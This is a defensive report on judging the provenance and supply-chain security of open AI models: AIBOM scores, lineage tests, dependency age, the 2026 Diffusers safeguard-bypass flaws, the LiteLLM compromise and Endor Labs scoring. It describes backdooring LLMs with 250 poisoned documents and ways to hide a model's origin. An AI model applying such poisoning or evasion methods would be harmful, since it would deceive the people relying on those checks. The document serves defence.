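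Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated a bill of materials for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, each with more than 100 downloads. They used a free tool from OWASP, a software security foundation. The tool gathers what it can from a model's card, configuration and repository data, and writes it in CycloneDX, a standard format for these inventories. It also gives each bill a completeness score out of 100. A company might use this score as a provenance signal because it is easy to produce.

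### How the OWASP tool calculates its score

The tool sorts the fields into five categories. For each category, it works out the share of fields that are filled and multiplies it by a weight:

score = P × the sum, over the five categories, of (fields present ÷ fields in the category × weight)

P is a penalty for missing fields that the tool treats as critical or important. Two or three missing critical fields reduce the score by 10 per cent, and four or more by 20 per cent. Five or more missing important fields reduce it by 5 per cent, and the two penalties can combine.

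| Category | Weight | Average share filled | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.00% | 8.0 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.75% | 16.4 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.9 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.8 |
| Total before penalty | 100 | | 57.0 |

A 5 per cent penalty brings the total to 54.2, close to the average of 54.31 that Erfan and colleagues report. Nearly every model therefore seems to have lost 5 per cent, and a few presumably avoided the penalty. The category minimums add up to 49.1 points, and 95 per cent of that is 46.6, which exactly matches the lowest score.

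### Why the score ranks models poorly

Nearly all models get the same 28 points from two of the five categories. Every bill had all the required fields, such as the name and version of the bill's own format, and almost every model scored exactly 40 per cent for metadata. The other three categories separate the models only a little. Overall scores run from 46.6 to 68.7, and the middle half lie between 50.9 and 58.1.

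A publisher could cross that middle range without changing the model, by adding information that has little to do with tampering. The figures imply that declaring a licence adds about 2.8 points, and that links to a research paper and a code repository add 2.5 each. After the penalty, all three together add about 7.4 points, slightly more than the 7.2 points that the middle half covers.

Only 38,542 of the models (39 per cent) name a dataset. Training data matters, but the formula gives it no special weight. Every field in a category counts equally, so the name of the tokenizer's class can count as much as the list of training datasets.

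The tool also checks only whether a field is filled, not whether its content is true or useful. Almost every bill has a description, but Erfan and colleagues found only 211 descriptions with more than placeholder text. An impostor who copied a well-known model's card would also get most of that model's score.

269 models tie for the top rank with a score of 68.7. Many are GGUF versions of well-known models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Converted copies like these are among the hardest models to trace, but they score well because their repositories have plenty of metadata and links.

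### Empty fields

Information missing from a bill of materials may be available elsewhere. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) reports that the OWASP tool found the technical paper for the language model OLMo 2 but listed the model's energy use as missing, even though that technical paper gives a figure of 131 megawatt-hours.

Xu and colleagues audited 26 models that can write code, looking for disclosures about ethical sourcing, such as consent, licensing and working conditions. The average score was 1.77 out of 5 when they read only the model cards, and 2.82 when they followed the references to other documents. Following the references also reversed the trend between releases, from 14 large declines and 7 large improvements to 7 declines and 16 improvements. But it can introduce errors, because a paper may describe a different version of the model.

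Some fields are probably blank because the tool failed to extract the information. None of the 97,940 bills had an entry for ethical considerations, yet Xu and colleagues cite a survey of 61,665 model cards in which 16.8 per cent had an ethics section. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction rules may affect which fields appear. A reviewer should therefore read the card and any linked paper before recording a model's provenance as unknown.

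### What a model inherits from its base model

Publishers on Hugging Face can name a base model in the base_model tag. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, note that the tag is optional and that nobody verifies it. They cite an earlier finding that more than 60 per cent of the site's models have no documented parent. Erfan and colleagues tabulate no field for the base model, so naming one appears to add nothing to the OWASP score.

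A fine-tuned model starts with its parent's weights, and training may change them very little. Bin Adil and Aamir compared samples of weights from Llama 2 and Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b, a fine-tuned version of it, and found a cosine similarity of 0.9998, where 1 means the two sets are exactly proportional. A backdoor in the parent could well survive such a small change and remain in the fine-tuned model, unlike hostile code in the parent's pickle file.

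Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) point out in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* that when an audit finds a fault in a base model, an organisation that runs many models has to find every model derived from it and then withdraw, retrain or strengthen each one. It will overlook some if their base-model declarations are missing or false.

Developers sometimes face disputes over which base model they used. In July 2025 an anonymous group claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. It reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two models on one measure of their weights, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied the claim, and the group's analysis disappeared from the web. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral party was able to rerun the analysis.

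### Testing for descent from a model's answers

Nikolić and colleagues designed a test that needs only the ability to send prompts to a model, so it can also work through an API. It has four steps:

1. Write many short prompts with no obvious continuation. "To be or not to" would be useless, because almost any model would continue with "be".
2. Send the same prompts to the suspected parent f, the model under test g and several unrelated control models, and record the first token of each answer.
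3. Calculate μ, the share of the T prompts on which f and g agree: μ = (number of matching first tokens) ÷ T.
4. Calculate the same share for g and each control model, and check whether μ is higher than all of them by more than chance would explain.

The controls are necessary because no fixed level of agreement proves that one model was derived from another. Two unrelated medical models may agree often because they learned from similar texts. Each extra comparison also adds a chance of a false match, so the researchers tighten the threshold to keep the overall risk at 5 per cent.

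They tried the test on more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, it found 80 to 90 per cent of the real parent-child pairs, and 90 to 95 per cent of the pairs it reported were real. That second figure depended heavily on the choice of controls. With only four picked at random, it fell to 55 per cent for general-purpose models and below 10 per cent for a more varied collection.

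Nikolić and colleagues' method did much worse in a later comparison. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tested it on 770 pairs of models with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters. At a setting that wrongly linked 1 per cent of unrelated pairs, the method found only 19.4 per cent of related ones. The main reason was that the researchers sent plain text to models without chat training and used chat templates for the others, which changed the first words of the answers even when the models were related. When they sent plain text to every model, the method ranked a random related pair above a random unrelated pair 98.8 per cent of the time, up from 55.6 per cent. The method is therefore best kept for models to which the tester can send plain text, but many hosted services apply a template first.

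Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem with multiple-choice questions. Their method, Stemma, picks 40 of 3,000 public exam questions that the parent confidently gets wrong, giving the same answer whatever the order of the options. It favours wrong answers that an unrelated model does not share. It then counts how often the suspect makes the same mistakes. At the same 1 per cent setting, it found 87.8 per cent of related pairs. It found 93.5 per cent in a second test, which varied the system prompts and other settings of the deployed models. Checking one suspect took 38 seconds.

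Suppose a company runs 200 models, 10 of which descend from a faulty base model (both figures are invented). Stemma would find about nine of the ten and wrongly flag about two of the other 190. A reviewer could manage a list of about 11 models, though one affected model would probably remain in use. Neither team tested its method against someone trying to hide a model's origin. Zhang and colleagues concede that a dishonest publisher could train a model to answer the public questions differently.

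### Testing for descent from the weights

An organisation that has the files can compare the weights directly. Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA tool reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model with 7 billion parameters. It samples the same positions in every model of the same shape, so it can compare the weights one by one. It also compares features such as how widely the weights vary in each layer.

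The tool made no errors on 13 models with documented parents and 107 unrelated pairs. With so few cases, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.8 per cent and its miss rate as high as 21 per cent (95 per cent upper confidence limits). The tool's makers chose the test cases, but they took each model's parentage from the publishers' own documents, not from the tag.

It can also read GGUF files, so it is useful for converted models. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B had a similarity of 0.998 to its original and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape. This is good evidence of the copy's origin, but it doesn't show that the converter changed nothing else. Bin Adil and Aamir note that rounding to 4 bits and light fine-tuning produce similar differences, so a small malicious change could go unnoticed among the rounding errors.

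For a model merged from several others, the tool can estimate the proportions. The publisher of Monarch-7B combined three models in the ratio 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But the user has to supply the list of possible parents. If the true parent isn't on the list, the tool may attribute the model to several more distant ancestors instead.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder or rotate the weights without changing its answers, which defeats three of the tool's four measures. The tool also can't read repositories that contain only PyTorch pickle files.

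Distillation causes a more basic problem. A distilled model, or student, learns to imitate the outputs of another model, its teacher, and need not share any weights with it. *Training Leaves Traces* counts students as unrelated to their teachers because its tests look for inherited weights, but Zhang and colleagues count them as related. Two tests could therefore give opposite answers about the same student and both be right by their definitions. An organisation worried about a backdoor should record the teacher as well as the base model, since a student might pick up unwanted behaviour from either.

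Other recent tests address narrower problems. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a method that matched all 76 derived models to the correct one of six base families. Because the method always picked the closest family, this result does not show how it would treat a model from outside all six. Similarity alone also can't show which of two models was derived from the other. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tries to determine this from the changes that each stage of fine-tuning leaves behind.

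### 250 poisoned documents

Knowing which base model was used does not reveal what data it was trained on. An attacker can put harmful text where a model maker will collect it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that this text does not have to make up a sizeable share of the training data to have an effect. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included poisoned documents, which were meant to implant a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish when its input contains a trigger phrase.

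The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. Larger models trained on more clean text, so the poisoned share of the tokens fell from 0.0035 per cent for the smallest model to 0.00016 per cent for the largest, but this dilution gave no protection. At the usual 20 training tokens per parameter, both shares come to about 420,000 tokens.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and an attacker might need more documents to make a model write insecure code on cue. The largest model in the experiment was also less than half the size of Nemotron 3 Nano, so the result may not hold for larger models. Even so, 250 web pages is few enough for one person to publish.

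A list of training datasets would almost certainly not have revealed the poison, because it names collections rather than individual documents. Assuming an average of 1,000 tokens per document, the largest model was trained on about 260 million documents, and about one in a million of them was poisoned. The model would still have had a backdoor even with a complete and accurate bill of materials.

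If researchers found poisoned data in a public dataset, an organisation with good records of its models' training data could identify the affected models in minutes, instead of having to suspect every model. The records need to cover the base model too, because the dataset entry for a fine-tuned model often lists only the data used for fine-tuning.

A dataset's name may not identify its contents precisely enough. Sheh and Geappen distinguish between the people who define a collection of data and those who store the data, who may not know that it belongs to a collection. If a collection is only a list of web addresses, its contents can change while its name stays the same. A hash of the documents, not just of the addresses, would reveal such a change, but it would not reveal whether the documents were poisoned from the start.

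### The G7's minimum elements

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published a list of minimum elements for an AI bill of materials, which it calls a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI. Cyber security agencies from the seven countries wrote it with the European Commission. The list covers the whole AI system, and seven of its elements directly concern provenance.

| Element | What it should record |
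|---|---|
| Model description | Capabilities, limitations and lineage, including any model used for fine-tuning or distillation |
| Model hash value | A fingerprint of the weights or other model files |
| Dataset identifier | A web address or other unique reference |
| Dataset hash | A fingerprint of the dataset file |
| Dataset provenance | Sources, collection, cleaning and labelling, and the method behind any synthetic data |
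| Dataset dependency relationship | Software used on the dataset, and any other dataset it largely comes from |
| SBOM author signature | A digital signature by whoever wrote the bill |

The two hashes are the main improvement over the OWASP score, whose tabulated fields include neither. They let a reader check that a bill of materials describes the files and data in question and not an earlier version.

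Lineage is covered less thoroughly, as one of several topics in the model description, alongside intended uses and known weaknesses. The list does not include the parent's hash. Free text would make it hard for software to trace a model to its parent and then to its grandparent. An organisation writing its own bills should therefore include a separate field for the parent, with the parent's exact version and hash.

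The signature guards against forgery. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) warn in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* that an attacker can invent an unsigned list of components or add harmful ones without anyone noticing. But the G7 list allows someone other than the model's producer to write the bill, so anyone could run the OWASP tool on a stranger's model and sign the result. The signature would prove who compiled the bill, but that person may know no more about the model's training than any other reader of the model card.

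The G7 elements are not mandatory. The group also says that a bill of materials is not enough by itself and that organisations need to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

### Records made during training

The most reliable time to record training data is during training. Radanliev and colleagues propose a format in which a bill contains hashes of the model, the software container and the outputs, but identifies the training data only by a structured description. A reader could therefore confirm which model produced a result but would have to trust the description of the data.

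Erfan and colleagues mention four systems that go further:

- AIBoMGen writes a signed bill of materials during training, including the datasets, the software environment and hashes.
- Atlas tracks a model through its life using protected hardware and a public log.
- Laminator uses hardware to support individual claims about a model.
- AICert ties the training settings, dataset hashes and resulting model together in a proof backed by hardware.

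Hardware can support such claims because some processors have a protected area that even the machine's owner should not be able to alter. Typically, the processor hashes the training program and data before the run and the weights afterwards, then signs the hashes with a key built into the chip. Anyone who trusts the chip's maker can check that this program and data produced these weights. The publisher can no longer leave out a dataset or claim another company's model as its own.

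This protection doesn't cover the quality of the data. If the dataset contained 250 poisoned documents, the processor would hash them with everything else and sign the result. An attested record would still let an investigator search the exact data for the poison later, if the publisher had kept a copy.

A publisher can't add such a record to a finished model without retraining it. An organisation choosing among existing models will therefore mostly have to rely on declarations and descent tests.

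### An ordering of provenance states

The following order puts verified information first, then declared, then unknown, and contradicted last. An organisation should rank the base model and the training data separately, since a publisher may document only one of them.

| Place | Base model | Training data | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Verified | A signed or attested record links the exact files of parent and child | An attested record links the data's hash to the weights | Accept the stated origin, and assess the parent or data itself |
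| 2. Supported | The publisher names the parent, and a descent test agrees | The publisher gives hashes, and someone has checked them against the data | Accept for most uses, and keep the evidence |
| 3. Declared | The publisher names the parent, but nobody has tested the claim | The publisher names the datasets, but nobody has checked them | Run a descent test, and ask for dataset hashes |
| 4. Unknown | No named parent | No named datasets | Read the linked papers, then test against likely parents |
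| 5. Contradicted | A test points to a different parent | The hashes or documents conflict with the claim | Hold the model until the publisher explains |

The safer overall place for a model is the lower of its places for base model and training data. Distilbert-new2 names its parent, distilbert-student, but belongs in fourth place because its training data is unknown. NVIDIA lists 141 datasets for Nemotron, which puts it third for training data unless someone has checked the list. A model with no parent can be placed on its training data alone, but a publisher's claim to have trained from scratch is also only a declaration until someone tests it.

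Most models on Hugging Face have no documented parent, so unknown provenance is too common to be evidence of tampering. A contradiction is more serious because an honest publisher should be able to explain it. It may have an innocent cause, such as a tag copied from an older version or a false alarm in the test, so the reviewer should repeat the comparison with a second method before accusing anyone.

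## Dependency age and the Diffusers flaws of 2026

The fifth signal, dependency age, concerns the software that loads a model, which matters even when the weights are well documented. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image, video and audio models, is a hard test for this signal. In 2026 researchers found flaws in it that let a crafted repository run its own Python code even when the user had left trust_remote_code off, and the newest release contained these flaws for weeks.

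The Hacker News (2026) reports 8.1 million downloads of Diffusers in July 2026. That total doesn't separate old versions from new ones, or downloads by people from those by automated builds, so it doesn't show how many machines still run a flawed version.

### How code got past the check

Diffusers loads a model in two steps. A download function fetches the files and checks whether the repository uses custom code. If it does and the user has not allowed this, loading stops with an error. Otherwise, a separate loader opens the downloaded files, determines again which Python code to use, and runs it. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) explains that only the download function contained the safeguard. An attacker therefore needed custom code that the check would miss but the loader would still find and run.

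Zaban and Shani of the security company Zafran reported two ways of doing this, and a GitHub user called Vancir reported three more.

| Record | Severity (of 10) | How code got past the check |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | 8.8 | The loader treated a file with a certain name as custom code, but the check did not |
| CVE-2026-45804 | 7.5 | The repository changed between the check and the rest of the download |
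| CVE-2026-44513 (three variants) | 8.8 | The check examined the wrong repository, or never ran because the model was on the local disk |

The second flaw gave an attacker a window of only about 0.3 seconds, when a user downloaded the model for the first time or forced a new download. An attacker could not reliably hit a chosen victim this way, but the owner of a popular repository could catch some downloads by repeatedly adding and removing hostile code.

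Zaban and Shani attribute all five routes to a gap between the time of the check and the time of use. That describes the 0.3-second flaw exactly, but the other routes work even if nothing changes between the two steps, because the steps follow different rules or Diffusers skips the check. Pinning the model to one commit therefore closes the 0.3-second gap, since both requests then fetch the same version, but leaves the other routes open.

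Version 0.38.0 moved the check into the function that loads all custom code, according to OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026). Zaban and Shani found a related flaw in Transformers, which can fetch newer code than the user approved. Transformers prints a warning but runs the code anyway.

### What a libyear measures

The usual unit of dependency age is the libyear, one year of lag in one package:

lag = release date of the newest version − release date of the installed version

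Suppose a server runs a version of package A released on 1 January 2025, and the newest version came out on 1 July 2026. Package A lags by 1.5 years. If package B lags by 0.2 years and package C by 0.8, the server's total is 2.5 libyears.

Developers use this figure to see how far behind a project is on updates. It is somewhat relevant to security, because maintainers usually fix flaws in new releases and researchers have had more time to find flaws in an old version. But the formula doesn't take flaws into account. For example, package A could be a harmless tool for formatting dates, while package B opens files from untrusted sources.

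The formula also treats abandoned software as up to date. If a project published its last release in 2022, that release is still the newest, so its lag is zero no matter how many flaws researchers find in it.

Models that share a serving engine also share its packages, so they all get the same dependency age. A ranking can therefore use dependency age to distinguish between servers, but not between models on the same server.

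### Diffusers 0.37.1, newest and flawed

Hugging Face released *diffusers 0.37.1* on 25 March 2026 (Hugging Face, 2026), six days after Zaban and Shani submitted their reports. The release fixed three ordinary bugs but left the flaws in place.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Lag of 0.37.1 in libyears |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March | Zaban and Shani report two flaws | Not yet released |
| 25 March | Hugging Face releases 0.37.1 | 0 |
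| 30 April | 0.37.1 is still the newest version | 0 |
| 1 May | Hugging Face releases 0.38.0 with the fix | 0.10 |
| 7 May | Advisories appear | 0.10 |
| 27 July | Zaban and Shani publish their analysis | At least 0.10 |
| 12 November | Hugging Face releases 0.43.0 | 0.64 |

Zaban and Shani date the fix to 30 April, but Ecosyste.ms (2026), an index of software packages, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* both give 1 May. Time zones may explain the difference.

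On 30 April an organisation with a perfect score for dependency age still had all the flaws, because no safe release of Diffusers existed. OSV lists 96 affected releases, from 0.0.1 to 0.37.1. It marks the version that introduced the problem as unknown, so the earliest entries may be there only by default. The project dates from May 2022, and the lag of the listed releases ranged from zero to nearly four years, so age did not separate safe releases from unsafe ones.

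The danger then rose sharply while the lag hardly changed. GCVE's *GHSA-J7W6-VPVQ-J3GM* (2026), an advisory published on 7 May, describes the first flaw and gives steps for reproducing it. An installation left at 0.37.1 was therefore open to a published attack from that day, well before the July analysis drew press attention. Its lag was a tenth of a year on both 1 May and 7 May. That lag would barely affect a composite score, and package A in the earlier example, with 1.5 libyears and perhaps no flaw, would look fifteen times worse.

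Users would not have learned much from the release notes either. The notes for 0.38.0, reproduced in Releasebot's *diffusers Updates & Release Notes* (2026), begin with new image and audio models. The fix appears further down as "Improve trust_remote_code", one line in a long list of changes.

In the autumn, the newest version of Diffusers was again flawed. Hugging Face released version 0.42.0 on 23 October and a security patch, 0.42.1, four days later to close another way around trust_remote_code. In the release notes, Hugging Face urges users of 0.42.0 to upgrade but does not say whether earlier versions have the same flaw.

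### LiteLLM and the malicious update

One day before Hugging Face released Diffusers 0.37.1, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package that lets programs call many companies' language models through one interface. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) confirms the compromise. The official advisory, reproduced by Openwall (2026), traces it to a stolen access token. LiteLLM's release process had used Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had already compromised.

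The malicious versions of litellm were 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. The code in 1.82.7 ran when a program imported one part of the package. In 1.82.8, the attackers added a file that Python runs automatically. Willison (2026) points out in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing this version was therefore enough. The malware stole credentials and tried to spread through Kubernetes clusters, groups of machines on which many companies run their services.

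FutureSearch (2026), the company that first reported the attack to PyPI, gives 10:52 UTC on 24 March as the time when 1.82.8 appeared. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* has the rest of the day:

- At 11:48, FutureSearch found the malware, because a mistake in it started so many processes that a machine crashed.
- At 12:44, the attackers flooded the public report with automated comments and used the maintainers' own accounts to close it.
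- At 13:38, PyPI blocked all downloads of LiteLLM.

The malicious version 1.82.8 was available for 2 hours and 46 minutes. During that time it had a lag of zero, while every safe version had a positive lag. A server that updated to it at noon improved its dependency age but had its passwords stolen.

METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* quotes LiteLLM as saying that customers using its official container image were not affected, because the image pins its packages to fixed versions. LiteLLM released a clean version, 1.83.0, on 30 March. But pinning would also have kept a server on Diffusers 0.37.1 long after a fixed version was available.

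### Waiting before an update

The LiteLLM case suggests the easy precaution of waiting a few days before installing a new release. Even a one-day wait would have avoided both malicious versions.

Three hours may be unusually fast for discovering malware, though. FutureSearch noticed it because it crashed a machine, and quieter malware could have lasted much longer. If every organisation waited a week before installing new releases, fewer people would run them during that week, and discovery would depend more on researchers who inspect packages without using them. PyPI says its staff and outside researchers try to find malicious packages, but describes itself as a service for distributing packages, "not a service for auditing them".

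The main objection to waiting is that it delays fixes. With a seven-day wait, a server would have received Diffusers 0.38.0 on 8 May, one day after the advisories. A fourteen-day wait would have left the server open to a published attack for eight days.

A simple rule can also pick the wrong version. A server that always takes the newest release at least seven days old would have installed Diffusers 0.42.0 on 30 October, three days after the security patch came out, and kept the flawed version until 3 November.

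Some invented figures illustrate when it is safer to wait a week before installing a release. Suppose that one release in 10,000 is malicious and that others would expose nine in ten of these within a week. Waiting then avoids 9 malicious installations in every 100,000 updates. Suppose also that one release in 50 contains an unannounced fix for a serious flaw, and that an attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using that flaw against the organisation during the week. Waiting then leads to 2 successful attacks in every 100,000 updates, so it is the better choice for an ordinary release. If the organisation knows that a release fixes such a flaw, it is safer to update immediately, because waiting would lead to 100 successful attacks in every 100,000 such updates and still avoid only 9 malicious installations.

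It is therefore sensible to wait before installing ordinary releases but to install security fixes at once. Attackers will know about this exception and may label a malicious release as an urgent fix. The LiteLLM attackers controlled the maintainers' accounts, so a statement from the project would have proved little. The exception should require an advisory reviewed by someone outside the project, such as the one for Diffusers, which OSV marks as reviewed by GitHub.

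PyPI has a signed record showing that Diffusers 0.43.0 came from the project's automated release process on GitHub. As with signed models, this guards against a stolen upload token but not against an attacker who controls the release process.

### Known flaws, published attacks and reachable code

An organisation can look up its installed versions in a vulnerability database instead of measuring their age. For Diffusers, the lookup works much better than measuring age, but only after 7 May.

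| Measure | Diffusers 0.37.1 on 30 April | Diffusers 0.37.1 in August | LiteLLM 1.82.8 at 11:00 UTC on 24 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag | 0 | At least 0.10 libyears | 0 |
| Published records of flaws | None | 3 | None |
| Was it dangerous? | Yes | Yes, with a published attack | Yes, on installation |

The official advisory for LiteLLM came out at 16:15 UTC, more than two and a half hours after PyPI had blocked the package. An organisation can use a vulnerability database to find out that it installed malware, but in this case the database could not have stopped the installation.

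Counting records is also a crude way to compare packages. The Diffusers problem can be counted as three records, five routes or one misplaced check. A package may have many records because more people have looked for flaws in it. Records can also appear late. Zaban and Shani say the one for the 0.3-second flaw came out on 20 May, but OSV's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) dates it to 15 July.

Evidence of exploitation is more useful for deciding what to fix first, but it varies in strength. A description of a flaw is weaker evidence than working instructions, which are weaker than a report of a real victim. Neither Zaban and Shani nor the press reports mention a real victim of the Diffusers flaws. In the GCVE record, CISA, the US cyber security agency, has labelled two links "exploit", which means that the linked page explains how to use the flaw, not that anyone has done so.

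One of those links leads to entry 13446 on Diffusers' public issue tracker. The fix is number 13448, and GitHub numbers such entries in order, so somebody probably described the flaw in public before the fix came out. At that time, the newest version had no published records and a lag of zero.

The remaining question is whether the server ever uses the flawed code. For Diffusers, the answer depends on how it loads models.

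| How the server uses Diffusers | What an attacker could use |
|---|---|
| Downloads the newest state of a repository | A hostile file, or a change during the first download |
| Downloads a pinned commit | A hostile file already in that commit |
| Loads a model from the local disk | Hostile code already in the local copy |
| Takes custom code from a second repository | Hostile code in the second repository |
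| Has Diffusers installed but never loads a model with it | None of these flaws |

This kind of analysis can miss a vulnerable server if it relies on too narrow a description of the flaw. The Hacker News says that the flaws affect anyone who loads models "with custom pipelines", meaning custom code for running the model. That wording comes from the advisory for Vancir's three variants. The two flaws that Zaban and Shani reported work even when the user hasn't asked for custom code, so a reviewer who relied on the narrower description could have cleared a server that was exposed to them.

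Reachability can also change without an update. A server in the last row moves to the first as soon as someone adds an image model to it. An organisation can use the analysis to decide which server to update first, but should not use it to cancel the update.

### What the 2026 minimum elements record

All of these checks need an accurate list of installed packages. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, published on 29 July 2026 with agencies from 13 other countries, replaces a US list from 2021. It applies to all software, including AI systems, but adds no fields specific to AI and refers readers to the G7's list for those.

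For each package, the bill should give the name, version, producer, licence, a hash and at least one identifier for looking the package up in databases. It should also show which packages depend on which. It has no field for a release date, so an organisation has to fetch the dates from a package index to calculate libyears. The version and identifier are enough to search for known flaws.

Hashes are new in this edition. They would have helped after the LiteLLM attack because the project published checksums for the versions it had examined, and a customer could have compared them with the hashes in a bill instead of relying on version numbers.

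Under the list, authors should also include indirect dependencies, the packages that other packages need. The 2021 edition required only the top level. Including indirect dependencies helps to find flaws, but it makes totals in libyears hard to compare. For example, if a server has 12 direct dependencies and 200 packages altogether, and both groups lag by an average of 0.3 years (invented figures), its total is 3.6 libyears under the old rule and 60 under the new one. An average would avoid this jump, but one badly outdated package among 200 would barely change it.

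CISA recommends combining the software bill of materials with security advisories, including a type called VEX, in which a supplier can state whether a flaw affects its product. When a new flaw appears, the organisation searches its bills for the affected package, then uses the suppliers' statements to rule out products that the flaw doesn't affect. The bill should mark missing information as unknown or withheld, so that no one mistakes a blank for a clean result.

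### Where age belongs in the order

The order below uses age only where it changes what an organisation should do. The seven-day limit is a judgement, based mostly on how quickly FutureSearch and PyPI dealt with LiteLLM.

| Place | State of the package | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No known flaws, at least seven days old, and the project still publishes fixes | Keep it, whatever its lag |
| 2 | No known flaws, but less than seven days old | Wait, unless it fixes a flaw that the server can reach |
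| 3 | No known flaws, but the project no longer publishes fixes | Plan a replacement |
| 4 | Known flaw in code that the server does not reach | Update on the normal schedule, and check again if the server's use changes |
| 5 | Version unknown | Identify it, then place it again |
| 6 | Known flaw in code that the server reaches | Update now, starting with flaws that have a published attack |
| 7 | Confirmed malicious release | Remove it, and replace every password and key on the machine |

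Risk in this order does not rise steadily with age. A two-day-old package ranks below a six-month-old one, but the older package drops to sixth place on the day someone publishes a flaw in it that the server can reach. A server should take the rank of its worst package, because 199 safe packages do not make up for a malicious one.

On 1 April 2026, Diffusers 0.37.1 would have ranked first. It was seven days old, its maintainers were active, and no advisory mentioned it. No public data about the package would have lowered its rank. The protection available then was to load only repositories whose Python files someone had already read.

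## Endor Labs' composite score for open models

Organisations can buy a score instead of collecting these signals themselves. Endor Labs, a software security company, launched one for Hugging Face models in October 2024. *Start Clean With AI* (Apostolopoulos and Harnik, 2024) describes 50 checks. VentureBeat reported that the company was scoring more than 900,000 models. In January 2025 Endor Labs added the scores to a tool that finds Hugging Face models in a customer's Python applications, so customers can also rank the models they already use.

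### Four categories and a weighted sum

Endor Labs currently groups its criteria into four categories.

| Category | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity | Many downloads and likes, a linked paper, a linked GitHub repository, use in many Spaces | Very few downloads, likes or Spaces |
| Activity | Discussion posts, pull requests (proposed changes) | None listed |
| Operational integrity | A popular organisation or large corporation as publisher, a permissive licence, details of metrics, datasets, base model, training and evaluation | A new model, restricted access, a missing or restrictive licence, no dataset information |
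| Security | Safetensors weights | Pickle, Keras, executable or Python files, custom code on loading, an author name similar to a popular provider's, example code in the read-me file |

Each category score is the average of its factors, according to Endor Labs' *Endor scores*, and the final score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × popularity + w₂ × activity + w₃ × operational integrity + w₄ × security

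Endor Labs says its weights reflect relevance and risk but does not publish them, so outsiders cannot calculate how much a pickle file lowers a model's score.

Endor Labs' criteria cover two of the five signals, file format and provenance. They cover file format in some detail. For provenance, they give credit when publishers name a base model and describe the training data, but this is at best provenance that the publisher declares. The criteria list no factor for signatures or dependency age. The launch list deducted points for models that Hugging Face had flagged, but the current criteria do not mention scan results.

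Endor Labs identifies file formats by name, without reading the files' contents. Socket, another security company, advertises a scanner that reads the contents, including the metadata in GGUF files.

A model also gets only one deduction for pickle, Keras and executable files together, so adding an executable to a repository that already contains a pickle doesn't lower the score further. A model that needs custom code to load gets no further deduction for other Python files. These rules avoid counting the same danger twice, but a pickle and an executable are separate ways to start an attack.

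The criteria change over time. In September 2025, Endor Labs' *AI model scores* listed pickle, PyTorch and Python files as unsafe but did not mention Keras models, executables or trust_remote_code. Endor Labs later added these, which was an improvement, but such changes can lower a model's score even when its files stay the same. An organisation should therefore record the date of each score.

### The case for a cheap score

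The score's main advantage is that it can cover far more models than a security team could review by hand. Public models' file names, download counts and model cards can be read without downloading the weights, so Endor Labs can apply the same criteria to hundreds of thousands of models and update the results automatically. A developer choosing between two sentiment models would see immediately that one is stored as a pickle file and needs custom code.

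Albrecht and Reitmann (2026), in *DCI*, make a similar case for ordinary software. Their Dependency Confidence Index combines nine factors for open-source packages. They accept that the index adds no information to the separate measurements, but argue that few developers will run several tools and that a single score helps developers decide what to examine first. They also want developers to see each factor's value, since a good total can hide a serious weakness.

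In SecurityWeek's *New Scoring System Helps Secure the Open Source AI Model Supply Chain*, Apostolopoulos, an engineer at Endor Labs, argues that the main danger comes from deliberately malicious models. He thinks an evaluation should mainly identify models with low reputation, because these are the most likely to be malicious. That is a reasonable starting point, because a week-old model from an unknown account deserves more suspicion than one Google has published for years. He also advises users to verify models they trust.

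### The fake Privacy Filter

The fake OpenAI Privacy Filter of May 2026 challenges that argument because the attackers faked a reputation. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), the account Open-OSS copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's PDF. The main change was an instruction to run the malicious script, which printed fake training output and disguised its download function as an integrity check.

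The repository had 667 likes and roughly 244,000 downloads, and HiddenLayer considers the likes almost certainly inflated too. Of the accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns, one of which was a first name, a last name and three digits.

The following table applies an interpretation of Endor Labs' published criteria to the repository. The company did not produce these results, and it may not have scored the model before Hugging Face removed it.

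| Factor | Likely effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads and likes | Raise | About 244,000 and 667 |
| Details in the model card | Raise | Copied from OpenAI, as far as OpenAI had supplied them |
| Linked paper | May raise | The copied link to OpenAI's PDF |
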